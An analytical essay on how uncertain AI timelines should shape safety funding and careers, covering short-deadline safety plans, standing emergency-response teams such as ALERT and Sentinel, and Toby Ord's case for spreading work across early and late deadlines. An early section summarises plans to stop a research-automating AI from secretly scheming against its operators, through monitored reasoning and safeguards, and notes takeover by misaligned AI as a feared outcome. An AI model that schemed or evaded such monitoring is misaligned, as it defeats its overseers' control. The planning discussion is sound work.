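*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimates the gain from correcting a mistaken forecast. A funder who was nearly certain of a medium deadline does 40% better by switching plans on learning that the deadline is short. The opposite correction yields a 20% gain. On Cook's best guesses, expecting too much time is therefore worse than expecting too little.

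### Plans for a deadline within a few years

These models cover how much to do early, but not what to do. In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, complained in *What's the short timeline plan?* that nobody had published a detailed answer. He imagined an AI company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and will follow any plan he gives it, as long as it delays the company by no more than three months.

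Hobbhahn's two minimum goals were for the company to keep thieves from copying its model and to make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research isn't successfully scheming, which means secretly working against the people who run it. He assumed there would be no scientific breakthroughs, major new laws or treaty, so the company would have to rely on better versions of existing tools. It would keep the AI's written reasoning readable, monitor it closely, and have safeguards that still work if the reasoning becomes unreadable. Hobbhahn compared this to asking whether a car could at least have brakes, before thinking about seatbelts or airbags.

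Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks*, also from 2025, is a plan for an imaginary company called Magma, which is within a few months of the leading AI developers. Magma expects AI to be able to automate AI research within three years, and thinks vastly superhuman AI could follow within another year.

How much time a company can spend on safety depends on politics. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorted plans by how much political will they need:

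| Plan | Who acts | Time available for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that mostly isn't interested | Almost none, and little computing power |

Ryan Greenblatt advises people to work on Plans C and D. He and Thomas Larsen have since drafted a roadmap for Plan C, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* (2026) summarises. In the roadmap, a responsible company starts with a lead of 1 to 12 months. It improves its AI until the AI could do both AI research and safety work in place of people, then pauses and uses most of its lead to make that AI trustworthy before handing the work over to it. Greenblatt and Larsen say that even under this plan, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most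 likely outcome, and that they expect companies to do something much less sensible in practice.

Plans like this also need many things to go right at once. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that must all hold for Google's April 2025 plan to work. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, the plan would have a 43% chance of working. It helps to have alternatives at each step in case the first method fails.

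A more ambitious approach is to postpone the deadline. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes how the US and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that, under a slowdown each country can verify, development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. If the total amount of safety work grows by 20% a year, ten more years would multiply it by about six, which no recruitment drive could do before 2030.

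One critic objected that researchers might still discover a method so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Others replied that the plan tries to slow research on such methods, though it doesn't stop researchers from sharing ideas. One of the plan's authors was open to stricter rules, but worried that they would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The same author said that Plan S, a longer delay the authors also describe, might be better still.

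### Objections to favouring early deadlines

#### Early scenarios may be hopeless

Someone who thinks disaster is unavoidable if AGI arrives within two years should work on scenarios where it arrives later. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney calls this "playing to your outs", a card player's term for playing as if the cards you need will come.

Whether to give up on early scenarios depends on how likely they are to go well and on whether later ones will go well without help. On the S-shaped curve, one more unit of preparation raises the chance of success, q, by an amount proportional to q × (1 − q), which is greatest when q is 50%. Suppose q is 1% in the early scenario and 30% in the late one. The extra unit then adds about 21 times as much in the late scenario. But if q is 30% early and 95% late, it adds more than four times as much in the early scenario.

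Cook and Corlouer found few cases in which a funder who expects AGI soon should still save for a later date. In their example, the chance of success if AGI arrived that year was only 0.1%, and the funder could expect steep gains from a few more decades of preparation.

#### Success may be worth more later

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, points out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. They compare full automation of AI research in 2027 with the same event in 2035, and think a handful of people are more likely to seize power in the 2027 case. Taylor estimates that the future after a takeover is avoided would be 29% better in the 2035 case, and MacAskill estimates 54%. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting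 it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well pass that test. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a couple of years. The percentages are fragile, and MacAskill and Taylor say they might have reached the opposite ranking on another day. The distinction between people and money is more convincing, since it rests on how long it takes to hire and train staff.

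Delaney finds the reasons for focusing on early deadlines a little stronger overall. One is that people who prepare for an early deadline can change plans if it passes, while people who prepare for a late one may not have time to adjust if it comes early. He tentatively suggests planning for the date by which a forecaster thinks arrival is 30% likely, rather than the median date.

#### Returns may not be logarithmic

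Cotton-Barratt warned that this assumption was "doing quite a bit of work". If the chance of success instead rises with the square root of total work, ten times as much work makes each extra unit about a third as useful, rather than a tenth. His first model then gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.2, or about 1, so early and late work are roughly equally valuable.

If returns rise at first, as they may in a young field, the result can favour late work. Not knowing how hard a problem is remains a good reason to assume logarithmic returns, but researchers should become less uncertain about the difficulty as they learn more about the AI systems they are trying to make safe.

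#### A missed date may cost credibility

Cotton-Barratt expected people to avoid early scenarios for fear of looking silly. If someone rightly gives AI a 1% chance of arriving soon, it won't arrive soon 99 times out of 100, and the chance will then usually seem to have been zero. He also saw a risk that if too many people prepared too loudly for an early date that then passed, others would stop listening when their attention was needed for the more likely late scenario. He thought it should be possible to guard against this.

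A contributor to *Enough about AI timelines* argues that dates cause panic and invite people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence. *AI 2027* is a partial test of this claim, since its title names a year. Millions of people read it, including US Vice President Vance, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. People did quibble with the forecast, and in January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post correcting misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed. But Kokotajlo, one of its authors, still had enough standing to testify to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026. The harder test will come if 2027 and the next few years pass without transformative AI.

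Much of the work of preparing for early deadlines doesn't require publicly naming a date. A company can protect its models from theft and monitor them for scheming without predicting when AGI will arrive, and both precautions will still be useful if it arrives late.

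## The case for a standing emergency team

A standing emergency team is a group whose members agree beforehand to drop their other work when something serious happens. It allows people to prepare without predicting when a danger will come or which one it will be. Kulveit and Leech argue for having one, starting from the common longtermist belief that this century may have unusual influence over the whole future. In *Hinges and crises* they reason that this influence probably won't be spread evenly across the century. They expect a few years and months to matter far more than the rest, and some of those months to feel like crises to the people living through them.

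If so, a small group may be able to do more during a crisis than in the decades before it. In a quiet year, someone who wants governments to prepare for pandemics has to guess which virus will come, who will hold office and what they will be willing to consider. A few weeks into an outbreak, she has a much better idea. Philosophers use the word "cluelessness" for our inability to tell whether an action will do more good than harm in the long run, and Kulveit and Leech think there is less of it during a crisis.

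During a crisis, powerful people make decisions with or without good advice, and new resources arrive. After a sufficiently alarming AI accident, much of academia might turn to a problem that only a small group had studied, and spending on it could grow by several orders of magnitude. The small group would then have a chance to influence what a far larger one worked on. Kulveit and Leech also expect crises to make some previously unthinkable policies possible. But someone has to have prepared, for example by drafting a policy in advance or building relationships with people who will take their calls, and Kulveit and Leech thought longtermists had neglected this.

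Their main example is COVID-19. They say its lessons apply best to dangers that unfold over weeks or years, that people can at least partly see coming, and in which governments and the public play some role. This would include AI that became dangerous gradually while governments struggled to understand it, but not AI that escaped its developers and vastly improved itself within hours, because no team could meet in time.

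### What responders learn

Kulveit left AI alignment for a year mainly because COVID-19 let him test his beliefs about how the world works. Work on existential risk gives very little feedback. A researcher who spends ten years working on AI safety may never find out whether she helped, because neither a catastrophe nor its absence would reveal much about her contribution. Someone who advises a government during an epidemic can often see within months whether the advice was good.

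In *What we tried*, Kulveit lists the problems he expected in epidemic modelling before he started Epidemic Forecasting. He thought modellers would keep their raw results private and work for prestigious clients such as the US and British health authorities, leaving most developing countries without forecasts. He also thought they would use confirmed cases where they needed estimates of actual infections, and would give single predictions to ministers who needed to know what would happen under each policy.

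He reports that all of these predictions proved correct. He was judging them himself, but the demand for the group's help is some evidence that he was right about the gap. The group soon received more requests than it could handle, and it turned away the health ministry of a country with more than 100 million people.

Over many hours of meetings with members of the Czech government, Kulveit learned that its problems closely resembled those that Dominic Cummings, a former adviser to the British prime minister, had described in Britain. He had expected governments to differ more. If they do fail in similar ways, a team that learns how one government behaves in an emergency will be more useful to the next.

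In *Against learning from dramatic events*, Scott Alexander argues that people who had already weighed a risk sensibly should prepare for it about as much after it happens as they did before. This is right for estimates of how often pandemics occur, since COVID-19 is only one more case. It is a weaker objection to Kulveit, who spent a year watching how officials, funders and journals behave during an emergency and so had many observations to learn from.

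### Three designs

In April 2022 Kulveit and Leech proposed ALERT, the Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team. It would have 30 to 50 reservists with ordinary jobs, each at least 90% likely to be able to switch to emergency work at two days' notice. Some would know about pandemics, AI or nuclear weapons, and others would have narrower skills that an emergency might require, such as running clinical trials. Kulveit and Leech expected to find reservists among academics, consultants and the self-employed. They also hoped to recruit doctoral students, who can often change projects without new funding if their supervisors agree.

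The reservists would belong to a "dormant" institution, probably a set of non-profits in the US, the EU and elsewhere, with cash in the bank and the legal power to hire people immediately. A permanent secretary would monitor the world for risks and call up the relevant team when a risk passed a threshold ALERT had set in advance. Every year the reservists would spend 7 to 14 days together on a wargame or a minor real instance of the problem.

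Epidemic Forecasting suffered badly for lack of a dormant institution. *How we failed* (Kulveit and Leech, 2022) describes how the group found a large funder in mid-2020 for a model that might have given Western countries about three months' warning of later waves. Oxford University couldn't accept the money in a way that let the group hire forecasters in time. The group then tried to receive it through a charity, but the funder could give only to charities it had vetted, and thought vetting too slow and costly for a $100,000 grant. Kulveit and Leech have an obvious interest in believing that the model would have been valuable, but lawyers and accountants could have solved the problem that caused the delay a year earlier.

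ALERT would have left most of the watching to one secretary. Sentinel, a non-profit led by the forecaster Nuño Sempere and the software engineer Rai Sur, puts far more effort into it. Its five part-time forecasters use software to sort through news and social media, and publish a weekly brief on events that could turn into global catastrophes (Sur and Sempere, 2025, *Sentinel*). In calm periods the brief builds an audience and a reputation, which Sentinel hopes to use when it has something urgent to say.

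Sentinel also had a reserve like ALERT's, with nine members according to Sentinel's *Emergency response team*. By November 2025, Sur and Sempere had decided that their version was "unnecessarily limiting and not scalable". They now want an alert system that anyone can join. It would record what each volunteer is able to do, so that in a crisis Sentinel could quickly reach the most useful people. They put the cost of the whole response arm at $425,000 for the first year:

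- $130,000 to build the alert system and run it for a year
- $150,000 for a head of emergency response
- $100,000 for a fund that responders could spend within 24 hours
- $45,000 for three drills

They had not yet funded any of it. For training, *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI* describes grim, a tool that uses AI to run many more simulated catastrophes than people could organise by hand.

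Zhang (2022), in *Early-warning Forecasting Center*, imagined a much larger centre, modelled on a hedge fund. It would employ 50 to 1,000 people and keep most of its forecasts private, partly because some might contain dangerous information. "Cold teams" would review every question every 3 to 12 months. "Signal teams" would look for news that should change a forecast, such as an unusual cluster of pneumonia cases, and "hot teams" would work out the new probability within a day. If that probability passed a threshold, the centre would alert a major funder or its own crisis response unit, whose members would mostly work very part-time until an alert.

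| | ALERT | Sentinel's 2025 plan | Zhang's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches | A secretary, helped by other monitors | Five part-time forecasters with software | 50 to 1,000 staff |
| Who responds | 30 to 50 chosen reservists | Volunteers who sign up for alerts | Funders, or a mostly part-time unit |
| What sets off a response | A risk threshold set in advance | The forecasters' judgement | A probability threshold set in advance |

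Zhang hoped for several weeks of warning before a major crisis. One reader asked what useful things people could do in that time, and how valuable they would be. Zhang had given the example of a virus as contagious as COVID-19 that killed everyone it infected. With two or three weeks' notice, biosecurity researchers could drop everything to work on it and others could warn friends in government. Zhang was much less sure what the warning signs would be for AI. The reader's question applies to every emergency team, because the value of an early warning depends entirely on what people do with it.

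### What a team has to achieve to be worth its cost

A simple model puts the main assumptions in one place:

yearly value = e × p × H − C

Here e is the number of emergencies per year, p is the chance that the team acts usefully in one, H is the harm it averts by acting sooner, and C is the yearly cost. Suppose there is one emergency a decade, and the team has a 5% chance of acting usefully and costs $1 million a year. It will then act usefully about once every 200 years, at a cost of $200 million each time. The team is worth having only if averting H is worth more than $200 million.

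In a pandemic it easily could be. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* cites modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 2020, or 48% of first-wave deaths according to the full *Module 2 Report*. If the team had brought the lockdown forward by that week, it would have cost about $8,700 per life saved. Bringing it forward by one day might have saved 4,300 lives, at about $47,000 per life, assuming that each day of delay raised deaths by the same proportion.

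Sur and Sempere suggest a different standard for existential risk. If the world had $20 billion to spend on removing a 10% risk, it could afford $20 million for each basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point). A $200 million action would then have to cut existential risk by ten basis points, or 0.1 percentage points.

| Change to the example | Cost per useful action | Cut in existential risk needed |
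|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | 0.1 percentage points |
| One emergency a year | $20 million | 0.01 |
| 20% chance of acting usefully | $50 million | 0.025 |
| 0.5% chance of acting usefully | $2 billion | 1 |
| $1.6 million a year, Sentinel's full budget | $320 million | 0.16 |

The yearly cost matters little compared with the other assumptions, because nobody knows p or H to within a factor of ten. Sur and Sempere expect dangers to become more common as AI becomes more capable, which would raise e. But the additional emergencies might mostly be small, which would lower H.

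H should include only the harm that nobody else would have averted. Before Kulveit started Epidemic Forecasting, he spent about two weeks trying to persuade better-placed people to do something similar. A standing team might have saved those two weeks, and it should get credit only for that gain. Two weeks matters a lot early in an epidemic but may matter very little in a crisis that lasts for years.

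A response usually has to succeed at several steps, which lowers p. Forecasters have to notice the danger, the team has to find a good response, an official has to listen, and the measure has to work. If each step has an even chance, all four succeed about 6% of the time. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* likewise recommends lowering estimates of impact in proportion to the number of people or steps involved.

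Sur and Sempere are far more optimistic. They estimate that Sentinel, with its full budget, would avert 3.5 basis points of existential risk, with a range of 0.4 to 11. If it acted usefully only once in 200 years, each action would have to cut existential risk by seven percentage points to produce that figure. Their estimate can therefore be right only if emergencies are more frequent, success is much more likely, or the forecasts themselves bring large benefits. They acknowledge that the estimate may be too optimistic because it is their own.

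The model also suggests that donors will find it very hard to judge such a team by its results. On the original assumptions, a team has only a 5% chance of doing anything useful in its first ten years, so an excellent team and a useless one will probably have the same record. That is a good reason to respond to smaller emergencies. ALERT's organisers planned to do so, partly to learn things they thought were hard to learn at any other time.

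### Idle talent

The people who would be most useful in an emergency usually have important work already, and being on call full-time would keep them from most of it. Kulveit and Leech concede that "benched" staff might cost too much, which is why they proposed a reserve. Exercises for a reserve of 30 to 50 people would still take 210 to 700 days of work a year, or roughly one to three full-time jobs. One reader advised them to start with a much smaller group so that early mistakes wouldn't become permanent.

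Sentinel looked for "capable strays", people who have no conventional job or can leave their work quickly. They give up less by joining an emergency team, but the team may be less skilled, because many of the best engineers and biologists have conventional jobs.

Existing organisations can also act as a reserve. Rethink Priorities, a research institute, moved five researchers to COVID-19 in March 2020. They didn't find opportunities better than their normal work, so it kept only one of them on COVID-19 for another six months. The researchers already knew each other and had other work to do outside the emergency, but the institute could spare them only because that work could wait. In an AI emergency, the obvious people to call on would be AI safety researchers, who would already be working on the problem.

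### Generalists and specialists

An emergency team can't employ an expert on every possible disaster, so clever people who are new to the subject will do much of its work. There is only thin evidence for the popular belief that good generalist forecasters beat experts, which would make this less worrying. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed the studies they could find. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters were ahead by about 3%. Leech and Yagudin thought expertise might matter more in complex fields such as machine learning.

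Generalists who only match the experts are still useful for some purposes, since they may be available when the experts are busy. ALERT would also have recruited specialists, and its organisers pointed out that forecasting an emergency and responding to it require different skills. Epidemic Forecasting combined generalist and specialist knowledge. Its forecasters estimated unknown quantities for a few countries, such as the true number of infections, and the group fed these estimates into an established epidemic model.

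The case for a generalist team is stronger when the missing work needs little expertise. Sur and Sempere cite VaccinateCA, a volunteer project that told Californians where to find unused vaccine doses. Pharmacies had been throwing doses away at the end of the day because nobody was responsible for publishing that information.

### Governments and existing agencies

Governments have emergency staff, legal powers and budgets that no longtermist team will match. Yet the UK Covid-19 Inquiry summed up the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late", even though it found that SAGE, the UK government's scientific advisory group, had provided high-quality advice "at extreme pace". One reason for the poor response was that the UK government hadn't given its advisers clear objectives.

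This makes a 5% chance of moving a British lockdown by a week seem optimistic. At 0.5%, the cost rises from about $8,700 to $87,000 per life saved. An outside team is more likely to be useful where advice is scarce, and Epidemic Forecasting chose to work with several state governments in Pakistan and with a modelling group for Africa. An AI emergency may offer less choice of whom to advise if a few companies and the US and Chinese governments make the important decisions. One of ALERT's organisers thought conflicts between great powers were unusually hard to influence from outside with "mere research and data".

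Even outsiders can duplicate each other's work. Epidemic Forecasting and another Oxford team, five minutes' walk away, released databases of government restrictions at almost the same time without having known about each other. Kulveit's group dropped its version because the other team had 100 volunteers, though he later considered the surviving database very hard to use for measuring which restrictions worked. A standing team with good contacts might have discovered the overlap in the first week. For that reason, another reader of the ALERT proposal doubted that the proposed institution should be dormant, and thought it should spend quiet years building trust with the organisations it would later need.

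### False alarms and overreaction

Kulveit and Leech wanted a "relatively low" risk threshold but also a high bar for activating ALERT. These are compatible if the team responds to small chances of very large disasters, but then most call-ups will be false alarms. Suppose the team is called up whenever forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and their estimates are usually accurate. Then 19 out of 20 call-ups will be unnecessary. If 40 reservists work for two weeks each time, the team will spend about 31 person-years on call-ups for each real catastrophe. If it acts usefully in only one real catastrophe in 20, it will spend more than 600 person-years for each useful action.

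Responding in stages would take much less staff time. If eight people spent three days checking each alarm before anyone called up the rest, 20 checks would take about two person-years. Zhang's hot teams would do much the same job as those eight people.

Longtermists can also waste a lot of time on an emergency even when no team has asked them to respond. *Overreacting to current events can be very costly* (2022), an EA Forum post, appeared when markets put the chance of a serious nuclear incident in Ukraine at about 5–10%. Many effective altruists planned to leave major cities if Russia used a nuclear weapon. Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Sempere co-founded, estimated that a person staying in London would lose 3 to 100 hours of life on average, or about six times as much if Russia did use one. Someone who moves to a remote cabin and gets 10% less done loses four hours of a 40-hour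 week, or 100 hours in less than six months. The post advised people who wanted to leave to pick a nearby town with good internet.

It also argued that effective altruists had given up more to avoid COVID-19 than the risk justified. Kulveit and Leech partly agreed. They thought that many of the community's early precautions were reasonable, but that people were slow to relax them, even after vaccination.

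One reader replied that effective altruists had seen COVID-19 coming but then put too much of their effort into not catching it and too little into policy. In 2022 the same reader saw many people discussing when to leave cities but almost nobody discussing how to make nuclear war less likely or protect thousands of others.

A standing team might correct both mistakes, since a few people would work on the emergency while everyone else kept doing their jobs. That depends on the others trusting the team enough to stop reading the news. Keeping most people at their usual work is also a reason to prefer ALERT's small reserve to Sentinel's open alert system, which could interrupt thousands of volunteers when only ten of them had anything useful to do.

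## The case for spreading work across early and late deadlines

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that longtermists should accept a very wide range of possible dates and divide their work across it. Preparing only for an early deadline, or saving everything for a late one, is a bet on a date, and he thinks nobody knows enough to make that bet.

Ord gives two reasons for the wide range. First, well-informed people from different fields have disagreed about the date for years, and when two of them disagree, each should expect the other to have the better view about half the time. Second, forecasters tend to give wide ranges themselves when they describe their views in full. Few people expect AI sooner than Kokotajlo does, but in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, the transcript of a July interview with Ord, he notes that Kokotajlo's 80% interval by then ran from nine months to 14 years.

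A single date is a poor guide to planning when the range of plausible dates is wide. Kokotajlo's March forecast implied a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after, and 24% later. A planner who prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would have about a two in three chance of being wrong.

Ord warns officials against choosing whichever credible date suits them, which he compares to a mayor ignoring a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, since they probably won't until AI is already transforming the world. In the interview, he said the town needs an evacuation plan because the volcano might erupt within a year, which is too soon to build anything, but it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava because the eruption might be ten years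 away.

For AI, this means putting somewhat more effort into early deadlines than their probability alone would justify, as Cotton-Barratt also recommended, while still supporting work that needs five years or more. Ord thinks governments do far too little about early deadlines, but he suspects that AI safety professionals may focus on them too much.

### A late deadline comes in a different world

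If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the US will probably have the same president, and the leading companies and technology will be much the same as now. By 2035, all of these could have changed. Nine years before Ord wrote, nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A financial crash may have wiped out today's leading companies. China may have invaded Taiwan, or spent 13 years building its own chip industry in response to American export controls. With unemployment above 10%, voters might want politicians to slow AI down for its own sake, and measures that no government would consider today could become popular.

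Someone working towards a late deadline should be wary of plans that depend on particular companies or officials. Ord also sees less reason for them to compromise their principles to please whoever is in charge now, or to follow the daily AI news. He told 80,000 Hours that building a European alternative to American AI would be pointless with two years left, but could be the most important project with ten.

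Forethought gives examples of work whose value depends on when AI research is fully automated. Outreach to high school students, support for junior politicians who may later reach national office, and an AI safety community in China are all worth more if this happens in 2035 or 2045. Detailed plans that use existing safety methods are worth most if it happens in 2027.

According to a post on the EA Forum, if climate change has very large effects within a decade, the cause will probably be an unforeseen feedback rather than the slow build-up of industrial emissions. Studying possible feedbacks is therefore better preparation for an early climate disaster than for a late one.

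### What a slow project loses

A slow project is worth something only if it pays off before the deadline:

expected value = payoff if in time × chance that the deadline comes after the payoff delay

After *The Precipice* came out, Ord thought there was too little time left to write another book, but he now thinks he gave this argument too much weight. A book takes five years, and he puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within that time at about one in five. The book therefore has 80% of the expected value it would have with no deadline. To beat a quick project that is certain to be finished in time, it would have to be more than 1.25 times as valuable (1 ÷ 0.8) when finished in time.

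If a writer thinks a book has a 50% chance of being too late, the book has to be worth twice as much as the quick project. It can be worth less than that if the quick project might also be late. Ord's book has to be worth only about 1.2 times as much as a quick project with a 95% chance of being in time.

Ord thinks these losses are often small compared with the differences between projects. In 2009 he could have only donated his own money, but he and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have joined, and he estimates that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. But this example was chosen in hindsight, and someone deciding whether to found an organisation today should use the average result for founders, including those whose organisations failed.

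He also thinks people avoid slow projects because they fear feeling foolish. If transformative AI arrived while his finished book was at the printer's, he would bitterly regret having written it. He would regret it just as much even if writing the book had been an excellent bet.

#### Two corrections to the rule

Ord adds that AI safety and governance are more neglected now than they will be later, which makes direct work on them more valuable now. He says this sometimes matters more than the chance of being too late, but doesn't put a number on it. If the field grows by 20% a year, it will be about 2.5 times as large when the book's readers join it, and each new person may then add only 40% as much as someone who joins today. The table shows how many times as valuable as the quick project the book would have to be, if both paid off in time and the field stayed at its current size.

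| Chance the book is too late | No correction for neglect | Work now worth 1.5 times as much | Work now worth 2.5 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 80% | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |

In Ord's example, neglect matters more than lateness if it makes present work more than 1.25 times as valuable. The calculation therefore has to include the effect of neglect as well as his figure of 80%.

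The rule also leaves out the changes in the world that Ord describes. A book can come out in time and still be useless because its subject has changed. If there is a 30% chance of that, the book's chance of being useful falls from 80% to 56%, and it has to be worth 1.8 times as much as the quick project even without a correction for neglect. A book about current export controls is much more likely to become outdated in this way than one about why human extinction would be bad.

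Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off should still stick with it about half the time after accounting for the deadline. He reasons that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. That is plausible for people with unusual opportunities, but he has no data on how common such gaps are.

### Why an altruist would diversify at all

Investors spread their money because losing all of it would hurt them more than doubling it would help. A longtermist who wants to reduce existential risk has no such reason to spread effort, since cutting the risk by two percentage points is twice as good as cutting it by one. If each project had a fixed expected value per person, everyone should work on the best one.

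#### Diminishing returns

The value of an extra person isn't fixed, however, because returns diminish. Suppose a community has 1,000 person-years to divide between work that helps only if the deadline is early and work that helps only if it is late. As in Cotton-Barratt's model, each doubling of the work on a problem adds the same amount to the chance of solving it. If p is the chance that the deadline is early, x is the work on the early case and y is the work on the late case, one more person-year adds an amount proportional to:

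early case: p / x

late case: (1 − p) / y

The best division makes these equal, which happens when the community splits its work in proportion to the probabilities. With a 20% chance of an early deadline, it should put 200 of its 1,000 person-years into the early case and 800 into the late one.

In this model, small mistakes in dividing the work only slightly reduce the chance of success. With the same range of difficulty as before, from 10 to 100,000 person-years, the best division gives a 45% chance of success overall, and an even split gives 42%. Putting 900 person-years into the early case and 100 into the late one gives only 30%. A community can therefore divide its work tolerably well without a precise forecast, but neglecting a likely case substantially lowers its chance of success.

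#### Work that makes other work more valuable

Some projects are more valuable when other people work on different ones. Suppose a good outcome requires both a reliable safety method and governments willing to enforce it, and each has an independent 10% chance, so the chance of getting both is 1%. The community could raise that to 5% by adding 40 percentage points to one of them, or to 9% by adding 20 points to each. Splitting the effort is better here even though neither task has diminishing returns.

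Ord gave 80,000 Hours a similar example. Governments may one day be willing to delay superintelligence by treaty, but only if diplomats have done some of the groundwork. Governments may also want to know that they could eventually have the benefits of AI safely after a delay. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio leads a project looking for a fundamentally different way to build AI with stronger safety guarantees. If that project has a credible method by then, a treaty would be easier to accept, and it would give the project more time.

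Slowing AI down also helps everyone whose project takes years to finish. One reader of Ord thought people did too much work on alignment and too little on gaining time. If a campaign to slow AI raised a five-year project's chance of finishing before the deadline from 50% to 60%, the expected value of every such project would rise by a fifth.

#### Different skills

People also differ in what they are good at. Suppose a machine learning researcher could do 10 units of good with a quick project or 6 with a slow one, while a writer could do 3 with a quick project or 9 with a slow one. Both think a slow project has a 50% chance of being in time, which reduces its expected value to 3 units for the researcher and 4.5 for the writer. The researcher should choose the quick project and the writer the slow one, even though they agree about the deadline. The writer should switch only if the chance of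 being in time falls below one in three.

### When to concentrate on one deadline

The model of 1,000 person-years assumes that nobody else will work on the late case. If people who join later will do B person-years of that work, today's community should put p × (1,000 + B) person-years into the early case, up to the full 1,000.

| Later work that could replace today's | Early case, if an early deadline is 20% likely | Early case, if it is 50% likely |
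|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 500 |
| 500 person-years | 300 | 750 |
| 1,000 person-years | 400 | 1,000 (everyone) |
| 4,000 person-years | 1,000 (everyone) | 1,000 (everyone) |

Taken to its extreme, Cotton-Barratt's argument implies that if later workers will do four times as much as today's community, everyone now should prepare for the early deadline, even though it has only a one-in-five chance. The case for diversifying therefore depends on finding work for late deadlines that people can't do later. Building a field over ten years is an example, whereas a three-month safety experiment can usually wait. Forethought likewise warns against putting off some work for late deadlines.

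Diversifying is also a mistake when work for one deadline is nearly as useful for the other. Ryan Greenblatt raised this objection in a reply to Ord. He thinks work aimed at early deadlines is usually still useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late deadlines is less useful if AI comes early.

Suppose early-deadline work keeps 70% of its value if the deadline turns out to be late, and late-deadline work keeps 10% if it turns out to be early. With a 25% chance of an early deadline, the two kinds are equally valuable:

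early-deadline work: 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.775

late-deadline work: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775

If the first kind of work keeps more than 70% of its value, it is the better choice, even though a late deadline is three times as likely. Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. He gave no figures for how well work transfers. Methods for monitoring AI probably transfer well, but three years spent on them won't lead to a senior government job.

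A small group may also have to concentrate on one project, because splitting it could leave too few people on either. A donor with $50,000 should usually give all of it to the best opportunity she can find, because her gift is unlikely to change the returns in a large field noticeably.

### One person's choice

If a community should do 20% of its work on slow projects, it is much better for one person in five to work on them full-time than for each member to spend one day a week on them. A book that takes two years of full-time writing would take ten years at one day a week, and would probably come too late. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* likewise argues that someone should cover each plausible period, but that individuals needn't prepare for all of them.

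Each person still has to know roughly what everyone else is doing. If 1,000 people all think an early deadline is 20% likely, and each prepares for a later one because it is more likely, nobody will be ready for the early one. Funders and career advisers can see more of the overall effort than an individual, and Ord particularly wants them to think about the balance between early and late deadlines.

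Ord is wary of advice addressed to everyone. He told 80,000 Hours he was frustrated by claims that people should only do work that produces results within a year. Under that rule, someone who needed a year's training before starting in AI policy would have to give up the idea, however good she might be at it. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, hadn't heard anyone go quite that far. Ord accepted that people who make such claims may only want to push others slightly towards quicker work, and that this might be a good thing.

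Ord agreed with most of Greenblatt's reasons, but thought they applied to some people much more than others. A theorist working on AI safety may well drift into something useless if she thinks she has decades. His counterexample was someone with a 50% chance of reaching a senior government post on AI by 2035. Ord's forecast implies roughly a 60% chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by then, so that person has about a 30% chance of holding the post before it arrives. Whether this is worth nine years depends on what else they could do, and for someone already well into a government career it easily could be.

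Which deadline to plan for also depends on the aim of the work. Greenblatt's main doubt about his own view was that perhaps much effort should go into making the future better, beyond preventing a disaster, and that this work may do more good if AI comes late. Forethought thinks such work probably does the most good if fully automating AI research takes more than ten years. Someone trying to improve how governments will share power after AI arrives may therefore have good reason to plan for a later deadline than someone trying to prevent an AI takeover.

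### If the deadline has become clearer

Since Ord published his essay in March 2026, some forecasts have become earlier and narrower. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported feeling somewhat more confident, partly because Kokotajlo had used three different methods to estimate when coding would be fully automated and got nearly the same date from each. By November, Lifland and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Before that, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

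Wiblin worried in July that the long tails of these forecasts might be less carefully considered than the rest. Brendan Halstead's August forecast somewhat supports this concern. His model gave a 70% chance of fully automated coding by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He felt this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. The adjustment is sensibly cautious, but planners can learn very little from it about what a world with slower AI would be like.

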